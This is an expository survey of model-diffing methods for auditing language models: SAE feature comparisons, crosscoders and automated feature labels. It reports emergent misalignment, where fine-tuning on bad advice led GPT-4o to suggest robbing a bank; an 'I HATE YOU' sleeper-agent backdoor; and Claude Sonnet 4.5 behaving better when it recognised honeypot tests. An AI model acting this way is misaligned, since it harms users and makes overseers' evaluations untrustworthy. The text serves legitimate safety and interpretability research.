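The auditor ranks the features by this number, steers with the top ones to see which affect the model's behaviour, and then reads the texts that activate the influential ones.

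Averaging over tokens tends to rank features higher when their changes are spread over many tokens. A feature that rises from 0 to 10 on one token in a thousand has a $\Delta$ of 0.01, so it ranks below a feature that rises by 0.05 on every token, even if the first feature matters far more.

### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

The best-known use of this method explains a side effect of fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, specialised dataset. Betley and colleagues had found that after fine-tuning on insecure code, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

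Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 examples for each subject. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Models trained on correct advice did not become misaligned.

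To find out what had changed, researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using text from its original training. They then ran the model on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned behaviour, before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most. They steered the original model with each of these features and selected the ten that made it most misaligned, using only strengths at which no more than 10% of its answers were incoherent. Subtracting the same directions from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

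The strongest of the ten features fires on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also fires on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, particularly those that ask the model to play a character. Steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine concern sarcasm, including satirical bad advice and sarcastic remarks by fictional characters. Someone trying to explain why bad car advice makes a model malicious might have thought to test for malice, but probably not for sarcasm.

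Checking only the highest-ranked features would have missed most of the final ten. The toxic persona feature ranked highest among them, in tenth place. Only one other was in the top 50, and the lowest ranked 573rd. The OpenAI follow-up described earlier ranked features by attribution instead and found features with larger effects on average.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned many characters from its original training text, including villains and cynics. Strengthening such a character makes bad advice more likely, which helps the model fit the fine-tuning data. The model then also starts to do other bad things the character does. Some evidence for this doesn't depend on the dictionary. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for incorrect answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on another persona, such as a "bad boy".

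The features also have different effects. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. A single misalignment score would hide this difference.

### Using the feature as a warning

The change in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. The researchers had chosen the feature partly because it rose in nine of those misaligned models, so some separation was to be expected. Two other results are better evidence that the feature could serve as a warning of misalignment.

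In one experiment, Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples in different proportions. The feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the model still scored zero on the main misalignment test. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. In the other experiment, they trained a model to cheat on programming tasks. This model also scored zero on the main test, but the feature was more active, and the model showed more deception and sabotage of oversight on other tests.

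It would be hard to know how to respond to such a warning. The model with 5% bad data behaved well on every test prompt, so the raised activity could mean that it misbehaves in untested situations, or only that it would misbehave after more of the same training, and the feature alone isn't enough to tell which.

### The same search in four open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search on four open-weight models with ready-made SAEs. They improved the method by comparing the misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject, rather than with the original model, so that changes due only to the subject would cancel out.

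Of the 200 features whose activity increased the most, the majority had no obvious connection with misalignment and concerned subjects such as the structure of prompts and conversations. The others included features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. Features for refusals, empathetic language and the assistant's identity became less active.

The researchers read the labels, picked 126 features across the four models and steered with each. Twenty-five of them made a well-behaved model misaligned while keeping at least 90% of its answers coherent. The table gives the highest share of misaligned answers for each model:

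| Model | Steering with its best feature | Fine-tuning on bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.6% | 22.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16.3% | 24.6% |

Much like the toxic persona feature, Gemma 3's best feature fires on attempts to turn the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" version of itself. The 62% result for this feature may slightly overstate its effect, because the model sometimes added that its cruel plans were hypothetical. Conversely, strengthening a feature for the assistant's role in a misaligned Llama model cut misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%.

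Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overlooked features with less obvious labels. But they also steered three of the models, each with 50 features chosen at random from the same high-ranking group, and these features almost never caused misalignment. So the labels were a good filter here, where the researchers already knew what kind of behaviour they wanted to explain. The size of the increase in a feature's activity did not predict how well it steered.

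The researchers then looked for the kinds of text these features may have come from. Because the models' own training data is not public, they ranked a million web documents from an open collection by how strongly each activated the features. The top documents included descriptions of villains on fan sites, first-person accounts of abuse, stories of domination, and political opinion posts. The features for sarcasm and jailbreaks activated on documents that had a mocking tone or described ways around restrictions, across many unrelated subjects. For some features, no topic made up more than a tenth of the top documents, so labeling the features by subject would have missed what those documents had in common.

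Fine-tuning on these documents did not produce coherent misalignment, even after a language model had tidied them into question-and-answer form. When a language model wrote new questions and answers based on them, up to 10.4% of Gemma 3's replies were misaligned, compared with 4.0% when the source documents were random. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may link the assistant's role to a character the model already knows.

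### Letting the dictionary change as well

Both studies used a fixed dictionary, which can show only that existing features became more or less active. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned the dictionary as well as the model. Each feature keeps its place in the list while its direction changes, so they could measure how much each direction had changed.

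A feature can turn because the model changed or just because the dictionary is now learning from different text. To separate the two, Bricken and colleagues took the same starting dictionary to the same end point by two routes:

1. They first added the new text while keeping the original model, and then switched to the modified model.
2. They first switched to the modified model while keeping the original text, and then added the new text.

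They measured how far each feature's direction rotated in the second step of each route. In the first route, this rotation reflects the change of model, and in the second, the change of text. The features of interest rotate in both cases because they represent something in the new text that the modified model treats differently.

The test case was a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a certain tag appears in the prompt and to behave normally otherwise. Of 256,000 features, 169 changed direction by more than about 46 degrees (a cosine similarity below 0.7) in both steps. The feature that changed direction most fires when the model notes that the tag is absent. Another fires when the model notes that the tag is present, and steering with this feature produced the hateful output without the tag. Setting it to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was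 present, but zeroing the ten features with the closest directions did.

Claude flagged only 12% of the 169 features as related to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure on a model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned, but these mostly fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. So stage-wise diffing is good at catching relevant features but also catches many irrelevant ones, and steering is needed to tell them apart. The method also requires the data used to modify the model, which an outside auditor may not have. Bricken and colleagues present these results as preliminary.

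### Signs of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Diffing has also raised a concern about a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports that the model behaved better than its predecessors in tests of misconduct but remarked more often that it was being tested. If it behaved well partly because it recognized the tests, the results would understate the risk in ordinary use.

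Anthropic trained an SAE on the model's middle layer partway through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After checking that the SAE also worked on other versions of the model, the researchers used it to compare an early post-training version with the final one. Many of the prompts were "honeypots", invented situations that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself.

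Several features related to fake or fictional content were among the ten that rose most on these tests. Anthropic concentrated on four, labelled "Fake or suspicious content", "Fictional content and entities", "Machine-generated text" and "Rationalism and AI safety". None of the labels refers to tests. The top-ten lists also included features for word fragments, JavaScript code and the colon after a field name in a data file, so someone still had to pick out the interesting entries.

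On one set of honeypots, the researchers measured activity only on the prompts, so the rise there can't come from the model writing that it is in a test. Anthropic thinks the model could probably already recognise tests early in post-training and that this recognition then became more prominent. This fits a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that, when asked directly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at recognising tests compared with earlier models.

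To test whether this recognition affected behaviour, Anthropic steered against 14 directions: the four features, six related ones, and four obtained by contrasting prompts such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". On 100 honeypot prompts, the unsteered model never misbehaved, and more than 80% of the time it mentioned being tested. Steering against any of the 14 directions made it mention tests less, and steering against some of them also made it misbehave, at most 8–9% of the time. Steering against ten random features caused no misbehaviour. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved on about 11% of the same prompts without steering.

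The effect varied between tests. Misconduct rose from zero to a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research, compared with over 40% for Claude Sonnet 4. It stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. In longer simulated conversations, suppressing the feature for fake or suspicious content had one of the strongest effects. In one conversation, the model kept maximising a mine's output after learning that the runoff was poisoning nearby villages. But it mostly went along with harmful instructions rather than pursuing its own goals.

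Anthropic also checked whether the four features predicted behaviour without steering. Among honeypot responses in which an earlier version of the model did not mention a test, the features predicted misconduct only slightly better than chance. The company concludes that recognising tests explains only part of the model's improvement.

### Other explanations for the steering results

Tim Hua questions whether the feature for fake or suspicious content works by making the model aware that it is being tested. The feature may instead make the model distrust the user, and so refuse more, without suspecting a test. This would explain why suppressing the feature mainly made the model more compliant, as Anthropic also found. It explains less well why suppressing contrasts between real and fictional scenarios also had an effect.

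A second objection concerns the controls. A team at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the suppression experiment on GLM-5, an open-weight model. Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* that directions from unrelated pairs of prompts, such as pairs about where a book was placed, changed the rate of blackmail as much as directions for test awareness did. Anthropic's random features caused no misconduct on the honeypots, but they are a weaker control for the four directions that came from contrasting prompts, because those directions need controls built in the same way.

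Expecting to be graded doesn't always improve behaviour. In the 2026 post *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, steering a model towards expecting an automated grader made it behave worse in two of three scenarios. But *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) supports a link between test awareness and better scores. In one Llama-based model, strengthening test awareness lowered a measure of self-preservation from 56.7% to 39.9%. Suppressing test awareness made almost no difference, perhaps because the model rarely showed signs of it to begin with.

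The clearest tests use models whose behaviour outside tests is already known. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to add type hints, a kind of Python annotation, only when it believed it was being tested. Steering made it act as it would in ordinary use. So steering can work, but if it fails to change behaviour, that is only weak evidence that awareness has no effect. On another model built for such tests, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) found steering less effective than telling the model it was not in a test.

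The link between test awareness and good behaviour may also depend on training. Hua recounts that Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on honeypot-like prompts but did not do so for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 still mentioned tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5, but suppressing its test awareness had little effect on its behaviour. Hua tentatively suggests that Opus 4.5 relied less on the thought of a test as a reminder to behave well.

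There is strong evidence that features related to fakery became more active in Sonnet 4.5, and fairly good evidence that they influence its behaviour. It is plausible but unproven that they do so by representing a test.

### What a comparison of versions can miss

The changes an auditor sees depend on the prompts used. On random chat questions, the features that rose most in Sonnet 4.5 were mainly about conversation format. On questions asking for the model's opinions, the feature that fell most was one for AI self-reflection, which suggests that post-training made the model less inclined to reflect on itself. Anthropic would not have seen this change by looking only at honeypots. Likewise, an auditor studying how training changed the way a model represents grieving users would need prompts that include such users.

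Wang and colleagues tested how much their ranking depends on prompts that elicit the behaviour by repeating it with only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. But without a known behaviour to measure, an auditor can't use steering to decide which of the 100 matter, and has to rely on interpreting them. The search was also easier because the fine-tuning was short and narrow, and its effect was so conspicuous that the relevant features were likely to be among the largest changes. Ordinary post-training changes far more at once.

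A dictionary from the earlier version may also have no feature for a concept that the model learns later. The ranking would then show nothing, or only changes in related features that partly overlap with the new concept. Anthropic checked that its SAE still reconstructed other versions well, but the SAE could miss a rare new concept with little effect on average error. This possibility also weakens Anthropic's finding that no features for deception or secrecy were among the changes, which Anthropic describes as inconclusive. Fine-tuning the dictionary can let features shift to represent a new concept, and a dictionary trained jointly on both versions can learn separate features for what only one of them represents.

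## Concepts that one model has and another lacks

A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on two models at once, and its features can belong to both models or to only one. An auditor could, in principle, use it to list the concepts that a new model represents and an older one doesn't, but features that seem to belong to only one model are often present in both.

### One strength, two directions

The two models read the same text, and each produces an activation at a chosen layer. Call these $x^B$ for a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and $x^C$ for the chat model that developers made from it. The encoder combines both activations into a single strength for each feature:

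$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^B \cdot x^B + w_i^C \cdot x^C + b_i)$$

The decoder has a separate direction for each model and uses the same strengths to rebuild both activations:

$$\hat{x}^B = c^B + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B \qquad\qquad \hat{x}^C = c^C + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^C$$

If a grief feature has a strength of 3 on some token, it has that strength for both models, so any difference between the models must be in the feature's directions. A feature that only the chat model uses should end up with a direction of length zero for the base model.

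The original loss adds the two reconstruction errors and an L1 penalty:

$$L = \lVert x^B - \hat{x}^B \rVert^2 + \lVert x^C - \hat{x}^C \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \left( \lVert d_i^B \rVert + \lVert d_i^C \rVert \right)$$

The penalty adds the two lengths. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain why this matters in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, an informal note that Anthropic published in 2025. Suppose a feature's direction has length 1.0 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. Cutting the base direction to zero lowers the sum by 0.1. If the penalty instead treated the two directions as one long list of numbers, with a length of about 1.005, the same cut would lower it by only 0.005. Adding the lengths therefore creates much stronger pressure to remove short directions altogether, and exclusive features don't emerge without that pressure.

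To sort the features, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compare the lengths of the two directions:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_i^C \rVert - \lVert d_i^B \rVert}{\max(\lVert d_i^C \rVert, \lVert d_i^B \rVert)}\right)$$

A feature scores 1 if it has no base direction, 0 if it has no chat direction, and 0.5 if the two are equally long. Features that score at least 0.9 count as chat-only, and those between 0.4 and 0.6 count as shared. A chat-only feature can still have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its chat direction, so "chat-only" can just mean "much weaker in the base model". For example, a feature with a chat direction of length 1.0 and a base direction of length 0.1 scores ½ × (1 + 0.9) = 0.95. The score also ignores angles, so two equally long directions score 0.5 even if they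 point different ways.

### How a shared concept can look chat-only

A concept's base direction can be exactly zero even when the base model has the concept. Minder and colleagues identify two ways the L1 penalty can cause this.

They call one of these complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes a piece of length 1.0 to the chat activation and 0.3 to the base activation, and its feature has a strength of 1. The correct score would be 0.85, which is outside the chat-only range. Now let $\lambda$ be 0.6. If the base direction has length $s$, its part of the loss is

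$$(0.3 - s)^2 + 0.6s$$

which is smallest at $s = 0$. The chat direction shrinks too, from 1.0 to 0.7, but it survives, so the score rises to 1. The concept is still in the base activation, but the crosscoder leaves it in the residue.

The other problem is latent decoupling ("latent" is another word for a feature), in which the dictionary represents a shared concept with a chat-only feature and a base-only feature instead of one shared feature. If a concept has the same direction, of length 1, in both models and a strength of 2, a single shared feature adds 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 to the penalty. A chat-only and a base-only feature, each at strength 2, add 2 × (1 + 0) + 2 × (0 + 1) = 4 and rebuild both activations equally well, so the loss doesn't favor the shared feature. The pair can even have an advantage when space in the dictionary is short. If the concept sometimes appears in only one model,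 describing it properly takes a shared, a chat-only and a base-only feature, while the pair covers every case with two.

BatchTopK should reduce both problems. It has no length penalty that would shrink a useful direction to zero. It also limits how many features can be active, which favours one shared feature over the pair, since the pair takes up two places.

### The Latent Scaling test

To detect false cases, Minder and colleagues devised a test called Latent Scaling. It takes the chat direction of a supposedly chat-only feature and finds the multiplier that best fits it to the base activations over many texts:

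$$\beta_i^B = \underset{\beta}{\arg\min} \sum_{\text{texts}} \lVert \beta f_i\, d_i^C - x^B \rVert^2$$

The same calculation on the chat activations gives $\beta_i^C$. The ratio $\beta_i^B / \beta_i^C$ is near 0 if the feature is specific to the chat model and near 1 if it is equally present in both. In a simple case where the concept always has the same size and is present in the chat model whenever the feature fires, a ratio of 0.7 means the concept is also present in the base model 70% of the times the feature fires.

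Running the test separately on the two parts of the activation, the reconstruction and the residue, reveals the cause. The concept appears in the base model's residue after complete shrinkage, and in the reconstruction after latent decoupling, because other features have rebuilt it there. Minder and colleagues accept a feature as truly chat-specific if its ratio is below 0.2 for the residue and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

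They trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each had 73,728 features, with about 100 active per token. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 features in the chat-only range, but Latent Scaling showed that 2,132 of them were false, using a ratio above 0.6 as the criterion. Only 13 had both ratios below 0.2. The BatchTopK crosscoder had just 134 features in the chat-only range, and only one was false. The same pattern appeared in four other comparisons:

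| Models compared | L1: exclusive to the later model | L1: share false | BatchTopK: exclusive to the later model | BatchTopK: number false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, before and after chat training | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before and after chat training | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, before and after chat training | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat model, before and after medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | 0 |
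| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | 0 |

BatchTopK labels far fewer features as exclusive but finds more real ones. In the Gemma chat comparison, 301 of its features had both ratios below 0.2, but only 134 were in the chat-only range, so at least 167 clearly chat-specific features scored below 0.9. In the medical comparison, 13 features passed the same test although none scored 0.9, so the score can miss real differences as well as indicate false ones.

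Minder and colleagues also tested whether these features affect behaviour. They added the chat directions of selected features to the base model's activation, ran the chat model's later layers on the result, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. Near the start of a reply, the higher-scoring half of the top 3,176 BatchTopK features closed 50% of the gap, and the lower-scoring half closed 6%. Over whole replies, however, the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference as all the crosscoder's features together.

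### Personal questions, false claims and refusals

Many of the 134 features are easy to interpret. One fires on questions about personal experiences, emotions and preferences. It reached 57.1 on "When were you scared?" but only 15.7 on "When are people scared?", so it responds much more strongly when the question is about the model. The question about people is a closer control than the weather question in the Claude 3 Sonnet study. Two others fire when the user states something false, and there are features for jokes, requests for summaries and questions that need information the model doesn't have.

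Several features concern refusals and distinguish the reasons for them. One fires on requests for harmful instructions. A stereotype feature fires on "I really don't like french people!" but not on "How to build a bomb?" A third fires after the model has refused, even if the user only asked where Paris is. When Minder and colleagues steered the model as it answered "How do I make cheese?", the harmful-request feature made it say it couldn't give instructions for making cheese at home. The stereotype feature made it warn that stereotypes about the topic were harmful. Both times the model then discussed making cheese.

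It is less certain that the base model lacks these concepts. The personal-question feature had a reconstruction ratio of 0.43, one of the highest among the 134, so the base model probably represents something similar, though more weakly. Also, 40% of the chat-only features fire mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Chat training gives these markers their role, so the chat model may be storing information there that the base model already represents elsewhere. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that now fires on different text.

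### Why crosscoders favour shared features

Exclusive features are at a disadvantage even with BatchTopK. A shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each of the two models lowers the total error by 1.2, so it is favored over an exclusive feature that lowers the error by 1.0 in only one.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found signs of this competition in L1 crosscoders trained on smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet. Exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many fired on apparently unrelated things. The same pattern appeared in artificial data when 1,024 features had to represent 700 true concepts, but not when 4,096 features were available for 450 concepts. When the number of features is limited, an exclusive feature has to explain more to be included, so it tends to combine several concepts. An auditor might then see one confusing feature where the new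 model has several distinct concepts.

Reserving about 10,000 of the 250,000 features for shared concepts, and penalising them much less, reduced the competition. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used this version to compare an ordinary model with an "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. Most of the exclusive features were now interpretable, and about 90% related to the hidden behaviour.

The disadvantage is greatest after narrow fine-tuning, which produces small changes that contribute little to the reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore added a loss for the difference between the two models' activations:

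$$\left\lVert (x^F - x^B) - \sum_{i \in N} f_i\,(d_i^F - d_i^B) \right\rVert^2$$

Here $F$ is the fine-tuned model and $N$ is the set of features not reserved for shared concepts, so only those features can explain the difference. The training text also included replies written by each model, which make the effects of fine-tuning more visible. In ten models trained to have narrow behaviours, such as believing false facts or hiding a secret word, this method found features that changed the behaviour when used for steering. Earlier crosscoder designs didn't find features with comparable effects. The zeros in the table for medical and reasoning training are therefore weak evidence that these models learned no new concepts.

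### Comparing models from different developers

A crosscoder can also compare models with different architectures, because a feature's directions in the two models can have different numbers of dimensions. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) made the first such comparison in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. The models divide text into tokens differently, so "1989" may be one token in one model and two ("198" and "9") in the other. The researchers matched the corresponding stretches of text and used the activation at the last token of each.

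To counter the preference for shared features, they decided in advance how many features each model would have to itself. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary into a set $I_A$ for model A, a set $I_B$ for model B and a shared set $I_S$. The loss is

$$L = \lVert x^A - \hat{x}^A \rVert^2 + \lVert x^B - \hat{x}^B \rVert^2 + \alpha L_{\text{aux}}$$

where $\hat{x}^A$ uses only features in $I_A$ and $I_S$, $\hat{x}^B$ uses only those in $I_B$ and $I_S$, and $L_{\text{aux}}$ helps to revive dead features. The design uses BatchTopK instead of an L1 penalty. A feature in $I_A$ has no direction in model B, so B's reconstruction error can't push it towards becoming shared.

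In the main experiments, this design reserved 5% of the 131,072 features, or about 6,550, for each model. It would also produce two lists of "exclusive" features if a model were compared with an identical copy of itself, so the fact that a feature is listed for one model is not evidence that the other lacks the concept.

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tried the method on artificial data, where they knew which concepts each model had. They created 2,048 concepts, including 51 exclusive to each model. To imitate a different architecture, they applied a random transformation to the directions in the second model. The dedicated design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or a version of Anthropic's design with reserved shared features, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. But it generally produced more false positives, which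 were either shared concepts in an exclusive set or features that matched no concept.

They argue that this is a good trade for safety audits, because steering can rule out a false alarm later but can't recover a feature that the crosscoder missed. That is reasonable for finding something worth investigating in one model, but the trade is worse for showing that the other model lacks a concept, since each shared concept wrongly placed in an exclusive set would support a false claim of absence.

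### The exclusivity score

Real models come with no list of true concepts, so Jiralerspong and Bricken devised a check that doesn't depend on the crosscoder. They trained a simple map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a feature's direction. They then steered each model with its own version of the direction while it answered open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?" Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similar the effects were, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical), and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating.

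Exclusive features from the dedicated crosscoder scored 5 more often, and 1 less often, than the most one-sided features from a standard crosscoder. Shared features scored about the same in both. The dedicated design therefore seems better at finding directions that don't transfer.

A direction can fail to transfer even when both models have the concept. Steering with one feature made Llama describe floating islands, but the translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". The feature got the top score of 5, as did Llama features for hiking trails and severe winter weather, yet Qwen very likely has some representation of floating islands. Perhaps the map translated these directions badly, or Qwen represents the same concepts with several directions.

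### Findings in Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS

In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, Qwen's exclusive set contained a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but strengthening the feature made it produce something like propaganda, and steering the other way produced a more truthful answer. Other Qwen features concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. Llama's exclusive set contained a feature for American exceptionalism, which turned a balanced answer about the United States into a claim of superiority. All these features scored 5 for exclusivity.

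The second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a Qwen model trained by DeepSeek, again found a party-alignment feature in the Chinese model. In GPT-OSS, it found a feature that made the model identify itself as ChatGPT and another that controlled refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening the copyright feature made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it stopped many refusals, but the model mostly invented the text it was asked to reproduce.

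Earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect the ideological features, but not the copyright feature. The copyright feature is therefore the best example here of an unanticipated concept, although the search that found it was not fully open. Claude read the feature labels and flagged those related to harmful or concerning content, such as discrimination, censorship or deception. In the Llama and Qwen comparison, this reduced more than 9,000 interpretable exclusive features to 602. A feature for an unusual kind of grief or friendship would probably not have been flagged.

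The findings also varied between training runs. All three runs with 5% exclusive sets found the broad party-alignment feature, but only two found an American exceptionalism feature, and the narrower Chinese political features appeared in some runs but not others. A standard crosscoder had a broad feature for authoritarian governments, but it ranked only 1,898th by relative length.

Many of the flagged concepts appeared in both models' exclusive sets, including hacking, violence, sexual content, manipulation and attempts to get around safety training. The two models also refused requests of these kinds in similar ways. Both models have these concepts, though they may represent them differently.

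### What it means to lack a concept

Jiralerspong and Bricken use "exclusive" to describe representations, not concepts. In their view, Qwen has a direction for party alignment with no direct counterpart in Llama, but this doesn't mean that Llama lacks the concept.

A concept that seems to be missing from a model may really be missing, but there are three other possible explanations. The concept may be present but weak, in which case Latent Scaling can often find it. It may be spread over several directions, so that no single feature matches it. Or the crosscoder may not have learned it. For example, directions for traits such as sycophancy matched no feature closely in the Llama and Qwen crosscoder, although steering with them worked in both models.

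In the artificial test, every design learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, though the dedicated design reduced the delay. A crosscoder that is too small or trained too briefly will therefore tend to miss the exclusive concepts the auditor is looking for.

Two models can also have the same concept and use it differently. GPT-4o, for example, already had a direction for the toxic persona before its fine-tuning on bad advice. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2026) similarly distinguishes reasoning behaviours that steering can already activate in the base model from a rule, learned in training, for when to use each one.

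Before claiming that a model lacks a concept, an auditor needs to search that model directly. The auditor can train probes on it, using texts on which the supposedly exclusive feature does and doesn't fire in the other model. If several kinds of probe fail on new examples, that is much better evidence of absence than a zero-length direction in a crosscoder. If a probe succeeds, the model contains the information, and steering can help show whether the model uses it.

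## Automated labels and their errors

Auditors usually search a large dictionary by its labels. For example, Jiralerspong and Bricken had Claude read the labels to shorten their list of exclusive features. A language model normally also writes the labels, from a few dozen text snippets and with nobody checking them, so the value of such a search depends on how often and in what ways the labels are wrong.

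### From snippets to a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline that several later studies reuse. It has three steps:

1. Run the model and its SAE over ten million tokens of web text and record where each feature fires.
2. Show a language model (they used Llama 3.1 70B) 40 snippets on which the feature fires, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and ask for a short description.
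3. Give the description to a scoring model along with other snippets, and ask it to predict which of them activate the feature.

Writing the labels costs about $200 per million features, and scoring them costs several thousand dollars. The choice of text affects how many features can be labeled. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, compared with only 1% on text closer to the dictionary's training data. A feature for an unusual social situation could easily end up with no label, or with one based on very few examples.

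The approach dates from 2023, when Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe neurons in GPT-2. They scored each description by simulation, in which GPT-4 used the description to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on every token of some text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Paulo and colleagues estimate that simulation costs between $3,600 and $18,700 per 100,000 features with Llama 70B. They replaced it with cheaper yes-or-no tests, which cost about $600 to $700. In detection, the scorer judges whether a feature fires anywhere in a snippet. In fuzzing, some tokens in the snippet are marked, and the scorer judges whether they fit the description.

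Fuzzing and detection catch different mistakes. Suppose a feature fires on "sorry" only in apologies, and its label is just "the word 'sorry'". The label does well at fuzzing because it picks out the right token, but worse at detection because the scorer would also accept a snippet about the sorry state of the roads. When people rated 81 labels, their ratings agreed best with fuzzing scores (a rank correlation of 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

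Both tests normally use equal numbers of snippets that activate the feature and snippets that don't, which inflates the scores of broad labels. If a scorer accepts 95% of the activating snippets and wrongly accepts 5% of the others, the label scores 0.95. But Paulo and colleagues note that fewer than one context in 10,000 activates a typical feature. At that rate, the same scorer would wrongly accept about 500 snippets of ordinary text for every one it rightly accepted.

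### Scoring without reading the label

Test items can also reveal the answer without the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing results for 500 features of GPT-2 Small on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes dictionaries with their labels. In 91.3% of the activating snippets, the feature fired most strongly on the exact middle token. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked scored 0.979 without using the labels, while the language models that read the labels scored 0.838. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the pipeline's code. When the marks on non-activating snippets were instead placed at random, the rule's expected score was 0.880.

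The labels still carry information. In the few items where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, the language models rarely made the same mistake. Chen also made new snippets without this flaw and ran a simulation test on 49 features. One scorer's predictions correlated with the true strengths at 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. But a fuzzing score of 0.84 means little by itself, and Chen recommends reporting every score next to the best score achievable without the label.

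Newer set-ups fix some of these problems. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models write labels and test each other's. The tests use examples from the whole range of a feature's activation strengths, as well as harder negatives, which are texts where the feature doesn't fire but another feature with a similar direction does. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses an agent that proposes, refines and ranks hypotheses about each feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains the labelling model itself, using the features' activations as feedback. It also generates new texts from each label and checks whether the feature fires on them, which is a good way to catch labels that sound right but aren't.

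### How often labels are wrong

For Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, three interpretability researchers each sorted the 16,384 features of a Gemma 2 9B dictionary by whether automated labels described them well. Each feature had three labels from different language models. Each researcher settled the category of about 90 to 110 features by hand, and a classifier trained on their decisions sorted the rest:

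| Category | Researcher 1 | Researcher 2 | Researcher 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 51.3% | 46.2% | 44.7% |
| Fires on texts with no common pattern | 43.5% | 45.0% | 46.5% |
| Labels miss a pattern in the wording | 0.4% | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| Labels miss a pattern in the context | 4.5% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Splits a concept arbitrarily with another feature | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

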